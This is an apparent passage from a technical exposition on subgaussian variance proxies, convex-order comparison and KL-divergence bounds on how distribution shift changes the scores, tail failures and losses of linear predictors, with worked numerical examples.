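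It belongs to the wider family of sub-gamma bounds, which assume ψ(λ) ≤ vλ²/(2(1−cλ)) for positive λ below 1/c. Several pairs (v, c) can be valid for the same distribution, and *Feasible Frontiers for Sub-Gamma Envelopes* (2026) shows that the best pair depends on the size of the deviation. In a numerical example, setting v to the true variance was optimal only in the limit of small deviations. Choosing v separately for each failure probability reduced the allowance by 4% where the distribution was nearly normal and by 30% for a failure probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. The resulting allowance agreed numerically with the one from the full MGF.

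### Computing the optimal proxy

Rearranging the subgaussian inequality shows that the optimal proxy is the largest value of 2ψ(λ)/λ² over all non-zero λ, or its limit at zero, which is the variance. If the largest value occurs at a non-zero λ, the ratio's derivative is zero there, so λψ′(λ) = 2ψ(λ). Atouani and colleagues solve this equation numerically, compute ψ′(λ)/λ at each relevant solution, and take the largest of these numbers and the variance. They published a Python package that does this for many common distributions.

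The procedure needs a known distribution. A maximum at large λ depends on rare values that a sample may not contain. Liu, Xu and Xing (2026) proved in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter* that, up to constants, no method can avoid an error determined by how much the ratio still rises beyond λ = √(ln n), where n is the sample size. As n goes from a thousand to a million, √(ln n) grows only from 2.6 to 3.7. Collecting more data is therefore a slow way to learn about the tails, and physical knowledge of the largest possible fault can be more useful than a large sample.

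### When the variance is enough

A variable is strictly subgaussian if its optimal variance proxy equals its variance. The variance can then be used as σ², and the bound is loose only because of the Chernoff argument and because the variable's MGF is bounded by a normal one. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that a weighted sum of independent, strictly subgaussian variables with equal variance is itself strictly subgaussian, so a linear score is strictly subgaussian when its features meet these conditions.

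Expanding ψ near zero gives two quick tests. For Y = X − E[X],

ψ(λ) = λ²Var(X)/2 + λ³E[Y³]/6 + λ⁴(E[Y⁴] − 3Var(X)²)/24 + smaller terms.

Strictness requires the terms after the first to sum to zero or less for every λ. The cubic term changes sign with λ, so the third central moment E[Y³] must be zero, which rules out the dust. The coefficient of λ⁴ then cannot be positive, so the fourth moment cannot exceed that of a normal variable with the same variance.

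Now consider a fault that equals −1 or +1 with probability p each, and 0 otherwise. Its variance and fourth moment are both 2p, so the coefficient of λ⁴ has the sign of 2p − 12p² = 2p(1 − 6p). If p < 1/6, the coefficient is positive and the variable is not strictly subgaussian. Atouani and colleagues proved that the variable is strictly subgaussian exactly when p ≥ 1/6. For the remaining direction, they show that the gap λ²p − ψ(λ) is never negative when p ≥ 1/6. For positive λ, the gap's third derivative has the same sign as an expression that starts at 6p − 1 and increases with λ, so the third derivative is never negative. Since the gap and its first two derivatives are zero at λ = 0, they cannot become negative either.

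If the outer masses p₁ and p₂ differ, the optimal proxy still has a closed form, 2(p₂ − p₁)/ln(p₂/p₁), as long as the middle mass is at most 4√(p₁p₂). Atouani and colleagues also proved that a variable taking N equally spaced values with equal probability is always strictly subgaussian.

All the distributions in the next table have the range [−1, 1], so Hoeffding's lemma gives each of them a proxy of 1.

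| Distribution on [−1, 1] | Variance | Optimal proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, ±1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, 0 and 1, equally likely | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Normal with standard deviation 0.5, truncated at ±1 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| −1 with probability 0.99, +1 with probability 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.427 |
| 0 with probability 0.99, otherwise ±1 by coin toss | 0.010 | 0.094 |

The last row shows that symmetry is not sufficient for strict sub-Gaussianity. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that the two are equivalent within some families of bounded variables, but a rare symmetric fault is not in such a family.

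A more general test uses the characteristic function E[exp(izX)] for complex z. Charles Newman showed in the 1970s that X is strictly subgaussian if all zeros of this function are real. *Strictly subgaussian probability distributions* (2023) relaxes this condition for symmetric X, requiring only that zeros with a positive real part make an angle of at most π/8 with the real line. For the symmetric three-point distribution, the function is 1 − 2p + 2p cos z. Its zeros are all real only if p ≥ 1/4, while the relaxed condition holds down to p ≈ 0.168, just above the exact threshold of 1/6.

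### Truncated noise

Real noise is often roughly normal but has limits, for instance because a quality check discards extreme readings. Barreto, Marchal and Arbel (2024), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for truncated Gaussian and exponential random variables*, found the exact optimal proxy for a normal variable conditioned to lie in an interval. For a standard normal kept between α and β, with α + β ≠ 0, it is

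1 − 2(φ(α) − φ(β))/((α + β)(Φ(β) − Φ(α))).

If the truncation interval is symmetric, [−β, β], the optimal proxy equals the variance, 1 − 2βφ(β)/(2Φ(β) − 1). This is the only case in which the truncated variable is strictly subgaussian. Truncating at ±2 gives an optimal proxy of 0.774, compared with 4 from Hoeffding's lemma, so using the optimal proxy reduces the margin an input needs by more than half. Truncating at −1 and 3 instead gives a variance of 0.616 and an optimal proxy of 0.717.

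One-sided truncation never lowers the optimal proxy. If the check discards all negative readings, the variance falls from 1 to 0.363, but the optimal proxy stays at 1 because the upper tail is still that of a normal variable. The mean also rises from 0 to 0.80, and this shift enters the stability theorem through ν.

Exponential noise is worse. Barreto and colleagues proved that a truncated exponential variable is never strictly subgaussian, and a short calculation shows how far its proxy can exceed its variance. An exponential variable with mean 1, truncated at b, has a new mean μ below 1, and its MGF at λ = 2 is exactly exp(b). After subtracting the mean, the subgaussian inequality at λ = 2 is exp(b − 2μ) ≤ exp(2σ²), so σ² must be at least b/2 − μ. When b = 20, the variance is still about 1, but every valid proxy is at least 9. Truncation makes such noise technically subgaussian, but the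 proxy depends mainly on the cutoff.

### A test case: shifts confined to ±√3σ

In the 2024 preprint of the failure theorem, Sanyal and colleagues give bounded shifts as an example that satisfies their assumption, saying that shifts between −√3σ and √3σ obey the bound with variance proxy σ².

The claim is correct for a uniform distribution, which the width of the interval suggests. A uniform variable on [−√3σ, √3σ] has variance σ², and *Central Limit Theorem for Rényi Divergence of Infinite Order* (2024) includes uniform distributions on symmetric intervals in a class whose members are all strictly subgaussian, meaning that their optimal proxy equals their variance. But a variable that takes the values −√3σ and √3σ with equal probability lies in the same interval and has variance 3σ². No proxy can be smaller than the variance, so σ² is too small for this variable. *Rényi Divergences in Central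 Limit Theorems* (2025) records that it is strictly subgaussian, so its optimal proxy is exactly 3σ².

The error triples the exponent. Take 100 features with weight 1, set σ = 1, and let each feature independently shift up or down by √3 with equal probability. With a proxy of 1, the probability that the score drops by 60 or more would be at most exp(−18), about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The true probability is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than 10,000 times as high. The correct proxy, 3, gives a valid bound of exp(−6), about 0.0025.

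One of two possible repairs is to use the variance proxy 3σ², which Hoeffding's lemma gives for every distribution on the interval. This divides Γ by three in the failure theorem. In the theorem's worked example, the guaranteed flip probability for an input with a score of 0.6 falls from 0.46 to 0.19, while the label of an input with a score of 0.4 is still almost certain to flip.

The other fix keeps σ² and adds an assumption about shape. If the distribution is symmetric around zero and its density never increases away from zero, it is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals [−a, a] with a ≤ √3σ. Each of these has proxy a²/3, which is at most σ², and averaging their MGFs preserves the bound. The original claim therefore holds for uniform, triangular and symmetrically truncated normal noise. It can fail when shifts are usually near the ends of their range, as with a lamp that switches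 between two settings.

### Comparing whole distributions

Zhang's theorem bounds an average convex loss by replacing the fluctuation with normal noise whose standard deviation is √(π/2)σ, about 1.25σ. The theorem concerns convex order, which compares entire distributions. A variable Y dominates X in convex order if E[f(X)] ≤ E[f(Y)] for every convex function f for which both averages exist. Since f(x) = x and f(x) = −x are both convex, X and Y must have the same mean. Y is a noisier version of X in the sense that, by a theorem of Strassen, we can construct the two together so that Y equals X plus noise whose average is zero whatever the value of X.

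For real-valued variables with equal means, the inequality holds for every convex function if it holds for the hinge function max(x − u, 0) at every threshold u. This is because any convex function of one variable is a straight line plus a weighted combination of hinges.

Zhang's proof, from April 2026, combines this test with the optimal proxy of a 0/1 variable:

1. Fix a threshold u. Replace every value of X above u with the average of those values, and every value at or below u with the average of those.
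2. The result takes only two values but has the same average hinge. Averaging can only lower the MGF, so σ² is still a valid proxy.
3. The formula for the 0/1 variable then limits the distance between the two values. If the upper one has probability p, their distance is at most σ√(2 ln((1−p)/p)/(1−2p)).
4. A normal variable with standard deviation √(π/2)σ has at least as large an average hinge as any two-point variable that respects this limit.

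The constant depends on which definition of subgaussian one uses. Davis and Power had solved the same problem earlier that month for variables that satisfy only the tail condition P(|X| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2), and found a constant of about 2.31. The tail condition is weaker than the MGF condition, so it admits more distributions, including one that meets it with equality at every t and requires the larger constant. Someone who takes σ from a paper that uses the tail condition must enlarge the normal noise by 131% instead of 25%.

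### The theorem for vectors

A loss that depends on several scores, as in a classifier with more than two classes, is a convex function of a vector. Michel Talagrand proved in 1987 that normal vectors dominate subgaussian ones, up to a universal constant, for semi-norms such as the largest absolute change among several scores. Semi-norms double when their argument doubles, so this result does not cover the hinge loss, which contains a fixed offset of 1. In December 2025, van Handel extended the comparison to every convex function. The proof builds on a result of Jingbo Liu, which uses many independent copies of a random process to reduce a general comparison to a highly symmetric case that earlier methods could handle.

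Song and Talagrand (2026), in *A very short proof of the subgaussian convex-order comparison theorem*, reduced the argument to about a page. They too work with independent copies:

1. Stack M independent copies of the subgaussian vector X into one long vector, and do the same with the standard normal vector G. The first long vector is still subgaussian, and the second is still standard normal.
2. For a convex f, the average of f over the M blocks is a convex function of the long vector. The long vectors for which this average is at most E[f(G)] + ε therefore form a convex set C.
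3. By the law of large numbers, the long normal vector lies in C with probability at least 7/8 if M is large.
4. Talagrand's 1987 theorem then implies that the long subgaussian vector, divided by a universal constant L, lies in C with probability at least 1/2.
5. By the law of large numbers again, the average of f(X/L) over the blocks is almost always close to E[f(X/L)]. Some outcome must satisfy both conditions, so E[f(X/L)] is at most E[f(G)] + 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the theorem follows.

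The result has already been used in pure mathematics, in *On Talagrand's Convexity Conjecture*. Its use for numerical guarantees is limited because the best constant in two or more dimensions is unknown. Zhang showed that this constant is at least 1.31 in two dimensions and 1.32 in three, so √(π/2) isn't enough for all subgaussian vectors. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) proves that √(π/2) is enough if the coordinates are independent, by applying the one-dimensional theorem to each coordinate. The unknown constant also doesn't affect a loss that is a sum of convex functions of individual scores, since the one-dimensional theorem covers each term.

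### What this gives for the loss of a shifted score

The loss of a single linear score needs only the one-dimensional theorem. Let ℓ be any convex loss, viewed as a function of the score for a fixed true label or target. The shifted score is ⟨w,x+ν⟩ plus the fluctuation ⟨w,δ−ν⟩, which has proxy σ²‖w‖². Adding a constant to the argument of a convex function leaves it convex, so we can apply Zhang's theorem to f(z) = ℓ(⟨w,x+ν⟩ + z):

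ℓ(⟨w,x+ν⟩) ≤ E[ℓ(⟨w,x+δ⟩)] ≤ E[ℓ(⟨w,x+ν⟩ + √(π/2)σ‖w‖G)],

where G is standard normal. The lower bound is Jensen's inequality, which says that noise can never reduce an average convex loss below the loss at the average score. The upper bound requires no knowledge of the shift beyond ν and σ², and it applies to the hinge, logistic, absolute and squared losses alike.

The constant √(π/2) in the upper bound can't be improved, because the bound is sometimes attained. Suppose a regression predictor is exactly right at the average shifted input, and the shift moves the input from that average by σ, either along w or against it, with equal probability. The prediction is always off by σ‖w‖, so the average absolute loss is σ‖w‖. The upper bound, √(π/2)σ‖w‖E|G|, is also σ‖w‖, since E|G| = √(2/π).

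A constant that works for every convex loss need not be the best for a particular one. For the squared loss of the same predictor, the comparison gives the bound (π/2)σ²‖w‖², but the average squared loss is the variance of the score, which is at most σ²‖w‖².

For the hinge loss, the best method depends on how far the average margin is from 1, below which the loss is positive. The table uses the predictor from the stability example, with σ‖w‖ = 0.1. The variance method uses only the upper bound σ²‖w‖² on the variance. The tail method integrates the Chernoff bound over all margins below 1.

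| Average margin | Limit from variance | Limit from Chernoff tail | Limit from convex order | Loss if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 1.2 | 0.0118 | 0.0057 | 0.0029 | 0.00085 |
| 1.4 | 0.0062 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Convex order gives the smallest limit, or ties for it, until the average margin is almost three standard deviations above 1. Beyond that, the integrated Chernoff bound is smaller, because the convex-order comparison inflates the standard deviation by 25%, which eventually loosens its limit more than the missing polynomial factor loosens the Chernoff bound.

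## What happens when the whole input distribution changes?

The shifts analysed so far add a random vector to each input. If the packing house buys from a new farm, no vector δ connects the new tomatoes with the old ones, so we can only compare how often each kind of input occurs under P and under Q. The density ratio dQ/dP is the factor by which an input has become more common. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(dQ/dP) under Q. It is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q gives positive probability to inputs that P never produces.

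Suppose that x is a subgaussian vector under P, where σ² now stands for the variance proxy of the inputs rather than of an additive shift. Then the average score can move by at most

|E_Q⟨w,x⟩ − E_P⟨w,x⟩| ≤ σ‖w‖√(2 KL(Q‖P)).

If the KL divergence is 0.5, for example, the average score moves by at most σ‖w‖. The bound holds for any Q with a finite divergence from P.

### From one distribution to the other

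The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function g for which E_P[exp(g)] is finite,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)].

To prove it, multiply the probability of each input under P by exp(g) and rescale so that the total is 1. The result is called a tilted distribution, T. Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖T) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[g] + ln E_P[exp(g)].

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is an equality exactly when Q = T. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) gives an equivalent statement, that KL(Q‖P) is the largest value of E_Q[g] − ln E_P[exp(g)] over all g, reached when g is the logarithm of the density ratio.

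The bound on the average score now takes four steps. Write Δ for E_Q⟨w,x⟩ − E_P⟨w,x⟩.

1. Choose g = λ(⟨w,x⟩ − E_P⟨w,x⟩) with λ > 0, so that E_Q[g] = λΔ.
2. Since x is subgaussian under P, ln E_P[exp(g)] is at most λ²σ²‖w‖²/2.
3. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives Δ ≤ KL(Q‖P)/λ + λσ²‖w‖²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 KL(Q‖P))/(σ‖w‖), where it equals σ‖w‖√(2 KL(Q‖P)). Repeating the argument with −w covers downward movements.

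Aminian, Behnamnia and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data*, use a discriminant argument instead of minimising. The quadratic λ²σ²‖w‖²/2 − λΔ + KL(Q‖P) is nonnegative for every real λ, so its discriminant Δ² − 2σ²‖w‖² KL(Q‖P) cannot be positive. The inequality also applies beyond linear scores. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, apply it to training a small "student" model on a larger model's outputs, with one training process as P and the other as Q.

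### When the bound is exact

Let P be normal with variance σ² in every direction, and let Q be P translated by ν. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖ν‖²/(2σ²), and the bound equals ‖w‖‖ν‖. The average score changes by ⟨w,ν⟩, so the bound is exact if ν is parallel to w.

For shifts in other directions, the bound can be very loose. Suppose each of 10,000 features moves by 0.1σ, with signs unrelated to the weights. The divergence is 50, so the bound is 10σ‖w‖, but the average score typically moves by only about 0.1σ‖w‖. This gap is the same factor of √d that separates random shifts from worst-case ones. It appears because KL(Q‖P) counts changes in all directions, including those that don't affect the score. Comparing only the distributions of the score under P and Q removes the gap. Their divergence here is about 0.005, which gives a bound of about 0.1σ‖w‖. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*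 (Xu, 2020) tightens bounds on losses in the same way, by comparing the distributions of the loss.

Replacing the true MGF with a normal one also loosens the bound. Without that replacement, the third step bounds Δ by the smallest value of (KL(Q‖P) + ψ(λ))/λ over positive λ, where ψ is the logarithm of the centred score's MGF. Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, proved that no better bound is possible from P and the divergence alone. Among all distributions within a given divergence of P, one that tilts P by exp(λ⟨w,x⟩) moves the average score the furthest and reaches the bound. (If the score has a maximum, a large enough divergence lets the average reach that maximum instead.) They also showed that for small divergences the bound is approximately √(2 Var_P⟨w,x⟩ · KL(Q‖P)), which depends on the variance rather than the proxy.

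The dust that settles on a feature with probability 0.01 shows both regimes. Its variance is 0.0099 and its optimal variance proxy is 0.107. If dust becomes twice as common, the divergence is 0.0039 and the average amount of dust rises by 0.010. The proxy gives a limit of 0.029 on this rise. The approximation with the variance gives 0.0088, which is slightly below the true rise because it omits higher-order terms. If the probability of dust instead rises from 1% to 99%, the divergence is 4.50 and the proxy's limit is 0.98, which equals the true change. The proxy has to be as large as 0.107 to cover this extreme case.

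### The converse

Bobkov and Götze proved the converse in 1999. Their theorem covers all Lipschitz functions, and Raginsky and Sason (2019) give a short proof in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications, and Coding*. For a single linear score, the theorem implies that if the average score differs between P and Q by at most σ‖w‖√(2 KL(Q‖P)) for every Q, then the score is subgaussian under P with variance proxy σ²‖w‖².

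To see why, let Q be P tilted by exp(λ⟨w,x⟩) with λ > 0. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality is then an equality, which rearranges to ψ(λ) = λΔ − KL(Q‖P). By assumption, this is at most λσ‖w‖√(2 KL(Q‖P)) − KL(Q‖P). That expression is at most λ²σ²‖w‖²/2 for any value of the divergence, which gives the subgaussian inequality. The same argument works for negative λ. If we don't know that the MGF is finite, we can cap the score at a large number N in the tilt and let N grow.

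The bound therefore needs the subgaussian assumption. If P is exponential with mean 1, it has no variance proxy, so for every σ some Q breaks the bound. Let Q be exponential with mean m, so that KL(Q‖P) = m − 1 − ln m. At m = 101, the mean moves by 100 and the divergence is 95.4, so the bound holds only if σ is at least 7.2. At m = 10,001, σ must be at least 71. The change in the mean grows in proportion to the divergence, so no fixed multiple of the square root of the divergence can bound it.

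The converse can also give variance proxies. *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) notes that Ordentlich and Weinberger found a divergence bound of this kind for 0/1 variables in 2005. Combined with Bobkov and Götze's theorem, this bound gives the optimal proxy for such a variable, including the 0.107 for dust.

### Selecting and deleting inputs

Often the target is simply part of the source. A farm may send only tomatoes that pass its own inspection, or a clinic may record only patients who return. If A is the event that an input is kept, Q is P conditioned on A. Its density ratio is 1/P(A) on A and zero elsewhere, so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(A)), an identity that Raginsky and Sason trace to Imre Csiszár. The average score therefore moves by at most

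σ‖w‖√(2 ln(1/P(A))).

Keeping half of the inputs moves the average score by at most 1.18σ‖w‖, and keeping 1% moves it by at most 3.03σ‖w‖. If the scores are normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, the most extreme selections move the average by 0.80σ‖w‖ and 2.67σ‖w‖, respectively.

The Chernoff allowance for a failure probability of 1% is also 3.03, because the Chernoff bound follows from the same inequality. Let A be the event that the score exceeds its mean by t or more. The average score on A is then at least t above the mean, so t ≤ σ‖w‖√(2 ln(1/P(A))). Solving for P(A) gives the Chernoff bound.

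When the selection removes only a small fraction ε of the inputs, applying this bound to the kept inputs is wasteful. It is better to apply it to the deleted ones. The overall average is the weighted average of the two groups, so if the deleted inputs have an average score D above the overall average, the kept inputs are below it by (ε/(1−ε))D. Since the deleted group is itself a selection with probability ε, D is at most σ‖w‖√(2 ln(1/ε)), and the kept average moves by at most

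(ε/(1−ε)) σ‖w‖√(2 ln(1/ε)).

| Method, for deleting 1% of inputs | Largest change in the average score |
|---|---|
| KL bound applied to the kept inputs | 0.142σ‖w‖ |
| Variance of the score alone | 0.101σ‖w‖ |
| KL bound applied to the deleted inputs | 0.031σ‖w‖ |
| Exact value for normal scores | 0.027σ‖w‖ |

The direct bound is almost five times as large as the deletion bound because it must hold for every Q with the same divergence. One such Q is a translated normal distribution, in which every input moves a little and the changes add up. Deletion can't produce this shift because it never makes any input more than 1/0.99 times as common. The two bounds are equal at ε = 1/2, and the direct bound is smaller for larger ε.

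The bound in the second row of the table uses only the fact that the variance of the score is at most σ²‖w‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score of the deleted inputs is within σ‖w‖√((1−ε)/ε) of the overall average, so the kept average moves by at most σ‖w‖√(ε/(1−ε)). Even this crude argument gives a tighter bound than the direct KL argument, so reducing a well-understood shift to its divergence can discard useful information.

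### Resilience

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) formalised stability under deletion in *Resilience*. They call a distribution (s, ε)-resilient around its mean if conditioning on any event with probability at least 1 − ε moves the mean by at most s. The deletion bound holds in every direction w, so a subgaussian vector with proxy σ² is resilient in Euclidean distance with s = (ε/(1−ε))σ√(2 ln(1/ε)), regardless of the number of features. They also used the same weighted-average identity to prove that a distribution is (s, ε)-resilient exactly when, in every direction, the average of its most extreme fraction ε is within s(1−ε)/ε of the mean.

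The original problem was to estimate the mean of a data set after an adversary has added outliers. If a fraction ε below one half of the points is bad, the mean can be estimated by finding any resilient subset that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points and taking its mean. The good data also make up at least a fraction 1 − ε, so the two sets share at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of all the points. Resilience keeps both means close to the mean of the shared points, and so to each other. The search may take exponential time, so this argument shows that the mean can be estimated but doesn't provide an efficient algorithm.

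The overlap argument also covers some shifts from P to Q. The total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If this distance is ε, the two distributions share a part with probability 1 − ε, and deleting the remaining ε from either one leaves that part. If the inputs are subgaussian with variance proxy σ² under Q as well, the average scores under P and Q differ by at most twice the deletion bound, or 0.061σ‖w‖ for ε = 0.01.

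The assumption about Q is essential here. If 1% of the new inputs have scores around 1,000σ‖w‖, the average moves by about 10σ‖w‖ while the total variation distance stays near 0.01. The KL bound doesn't need the assumption because such inputs make the divergence very large. If P is normal, the divergence is about 5,000 and the bound is about 100σ‖w‖, which is too loose to be useful.

### A stable average can hide a large change in the tails

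Guarantees for linear predictors usually concern rare failures, and a bound on the average score tells us little about those. Let A be the event that the score crosses a safety limit, and suppose this happens on one input in a million under P, so P(A) = 10⁻⁶. How large Q(A) can be depends on how we measure the distance between P and Q.

If the density ratio never exceeds 10, then Q(A) is at most 10·P(A) = 10⁻⁵, because Q(A) is the integral of the density ratio over A with respect to P.

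The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the average under P of (dQ/dP − 1)², so it allows a large density ratio on a small set. The change Q(A) − P(A) equals the average under P of (dQ/dP − 1)(1_A − P(A)), where 1_A is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + √(χ²(Q‖P) · P(A)(1 − P(A))).

With a chi-squared divergence of 10, this is 0.0032. The limit can't be improved, because a distribution whose density ratio takes one value on A and another outside A reaches it.

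For a KL divergence of 1, put g = λ·1_A in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

λQ(A) ≤ 1 + ln(1 + P(A)(exp(λ) − 1)).

Choosing exp(λ) = 1 + 1/P(A) makes the logarithm equal to ln 2 and λ about 13.8, so Q(A) is at most 1.693/13.8 ≈ 0.12. The best λ lowers the bound to 0.095, which is the exact maximum of Q(A).

| Limit on the shift | Largest Q(A) if P(A) = 10⁻⁶ | Largest KL divergence it allows |
|---|---|---|
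| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.00001 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 10 | 0.0032 | 2.40 |
| KL divergence of 1 | 0.095 | 1 |

The last column follows from Jensen's inequality, which gives KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1 + χ²(Q‖P)). The limit on the density ratio permits more than twice the KL divergence allowed in the bottom row, yet its bound on the probability of the rare event is almost 10,000 times smaller.

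In the bottom row, the average score moves by at most 1.41σ‖w‖, but a one-in-a-million failure can become a one-in-eleven failure in the worst case. If the scores are normal and the whole distribution moves by 1.41 standard deviations, which also gives a divergence of 1, the failure probability rises only to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Making the event rarer under P lowers the limit on Q(A) very slowly, roughly like 1/ln(1/P(A)). To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% under Q, P(A) would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁶.

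When the shift comes from selecting inputs, we know the density ratio and don't need to rely on the divergence. A process that keeps at least a tenth of the inputs can multiply any failure probability by at most 10. Deleting 1% of the inputs can raise a probability of 10⁻⁶ to at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. If we knew only that the KL divergence was 0.01, we couldn't rule out a rise to about 0.0016.

### Accuracy and average losses

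A loss depends on the label as well as the input, so P and Q must describe pairs (x, y). The KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs is the divergence between the input distributions plus the average divergence, over inputs from Q, between the two distributions of the label given the input. Under covariate shift the second part is zero. In the chutney example the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so the second part is infinite and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

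Accuracy is the average of a 0/1 variable, which has a variance proxy of at most 1/4 by Hoeffding's lemma. The KL bound then shows that accuracy changes by at most √(KL(Q‖P)/2), which is Pinsker's inequality. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) notes that Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality are equivalent, by a special case of Bobkov and Götze's theorem. For a divergence of 0.02 and a source error of 5%, Pinsker's inequality limits the target error to 15%. As with the rare event, using the exact distribution of the 0/1 variable gives a tighter limit, here 9.9%.

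Pinsker's inequality gives a poor bound for an average over many inputs. The KL divergence for a batch of n independent inputs is n times that for one input, so applying the inequality to the range of the batch's average loss gives a bound that grows like √n. Gourgoulias and colleagues avoid this by using the MGF of the average, whose variance proxy shrinks by a factor of n and cancels the growth in the divergence.

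For losses without an upper limit, let Z be the margin in classification or the prediction error in regression, and suppose that Z has variance proxy s² under P. A loss ℓ(Z) is L-Lipschitz if it never changes more than L times as fast as Z. The hinge loss is 1-Lipschitz, for example. Such a loss is subgaussian too, with proxy at most 2L²s²:

1. Let Z′ be an independent copy of Z. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the average loss E[ℓ(Z)] with ℓ(Z′) cannot lower the MGF of ℓ(Z) − E[ℓ(Z)].
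2. The difference ℓ(Z) − ℓ(Z′) is symmetric around zero and at most L|Z − Z′| in size, so replacing it with L(Z − Z′) cannot lower the MGF either.
3. By the sum rule, L(Z − Z′) has proxy 2L²s².

The average loss therefore changes by at most 2Ls√(KL(Q‖P)). If Z is normal, a classical result that Raginsky and Sason describe shows that L²s² is a valid proxy, which lowers the limit to Ls√(2 KL(Q‖P)). For the hinge loss with s = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the two limits are 0.14 and 0.10.

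These bounds apply to a fixed predictor, but they also limit how much harder the task has become. Xu observes that the best achievable average loss under Q is at most the average loss under Q of the best predictor for P. The best achievable loss therefore rises by no more than that predictor's loss.

### Squared error

The squared error Z² is subexponential rather than subgaussian, so its MGF is infinite for large λ and the step that chose the best λ has to change. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) proves that if Z has mean zero and proxy s², then E[exp(λZ²)] is at most 1 + 8λs² for λ between 0 and 1/(4s²). Substituting this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and letting λ approach the upper end gives

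E_Q[Z²] ≤ 4s²(KL(Q‖P) + ln 3).

A sharper MGF bound leads to a better constant. For a standard normal G independent of Z, exp(λZ²) is the average of exp(√(2λ)GZ) over G. Averaging over Z first and using the subgaussian inequality leaves the average of exp(λs²G²), which is (1 − 2λs²)^(−1/2) for λ < 1/(2s²). The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives

E_Q[Z²] ≤ s²(1 + 2√(KL(Q‖P)) + 2 KL(Q‖P)).

For small shifts the square root dominates, as it does for Lipschitz losses. Once the divergence exceeds 1, the linear term is larger.

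The linear term is unavoidable. If Z is normal and its variance rises from s² to as², the divergence is (a − 1 − ln a)/2, so for large a the squared error increases by about 2s² per unit of divergence. At a divergence of 1, this change in variance raises the squared error to 4.51s², the exact maximum. The formula above gives 5s², and the cruder lemma gives 8.4s². Shifting the mean of Z with the same divergence would raise the squared error only to 3s². The most harmful shift for squared error therefore increases the spread of the errors without changing their mean, so a monitor that tracks only the average prediction error would miss it.

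### When the KL divergence is infinite

Suppose a feature is uniform between 0 and 1 under P and between 0.01 and 1.01 under Q. Its mean moves by only 0.01, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because 1% of the inputs under Q lie where P has zero density.

Exchanging P and Q sometimes helps, because the bound σ‖w‖√(2 KL(P‖Q)) also holds if the inputs are subgaussian under Q with variance proxy σ². It doesn't help in the uniform example, where KL(P‖Q) is infinite too. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (Masiha, Gohari and colleagues, 2022) measures the mismatch in this direction for learned predictors, and its bound contains a mismatch term that more training data does not remove.

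A second option is to compare both distributions with their equal mixture M = (P + Q)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). Neither P nor Q is ever more than twice as dense as M, so JS is at most ln 2. The mean of M lies halfway between the other two, which makes the change from P to Q twice the change from M to either one. Applying the KL bound from M to whichever of P and Q is closer gives

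|E_Q⟨w,x⟩ − E_P⟨w,x⟩| ≤ 2τ‖w‖√(2 JS),

where τ² is the variance proxy of the inputs under M. Aminian, Masiha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions*, developed this approach for more general losses and mixtures.

The drawback is that the tail assumption now concerns M, which includes the unknown Q. If the average scores under P and Q differ by D, the variance of the score under M is at least D²/4, so τ‖w‖ is at least D/2. We therefore can't set τ without already having a limit on D. The bound is useful mainly when the inputs have a known range. In the uniform example with w = 1, JS is 0.0069 and Hoeffding's lemma gives τ = 0.505, so the bound on D is 0.12, about twelve times its true value.

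The Wasserstein distance works much better there, because it measures how far probability has to travel. Raginsky and Sason explain it in terms of reshaping one pile of sand into another. W₁(P,Q) is the smallest average distance E‖x′ − x‖ over all ways of pairing inputs x from P with inputs x′ from Q. For any pairing, the average score changes by E⟨w,x′−x⟩, which is at most ‖w‖E‖x′ − x‖ in size. Choosing the best pairing gives

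|E_Q⟨w,x⟩ − E_P⟨w,x⟩| ≤ ‖w‖ · W₁(P,Q).

This bound requires finite averages but no assumption about tails. In the uniform example, it gives exactly 0.01. If the best pairing leaves labels unchanged, multiplying the bound by L bounds the change in average loss for any loss that is L-Lipschitz in the score.

In *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, Chao and Dobriban (2023) explain that a small total variation distance allows a few data points to change arbitrarily, while a small Wasserstein distance allows every point to move slightly. They consider the latter a better description of differences in imaging between hospitals, as in Camelyon17.

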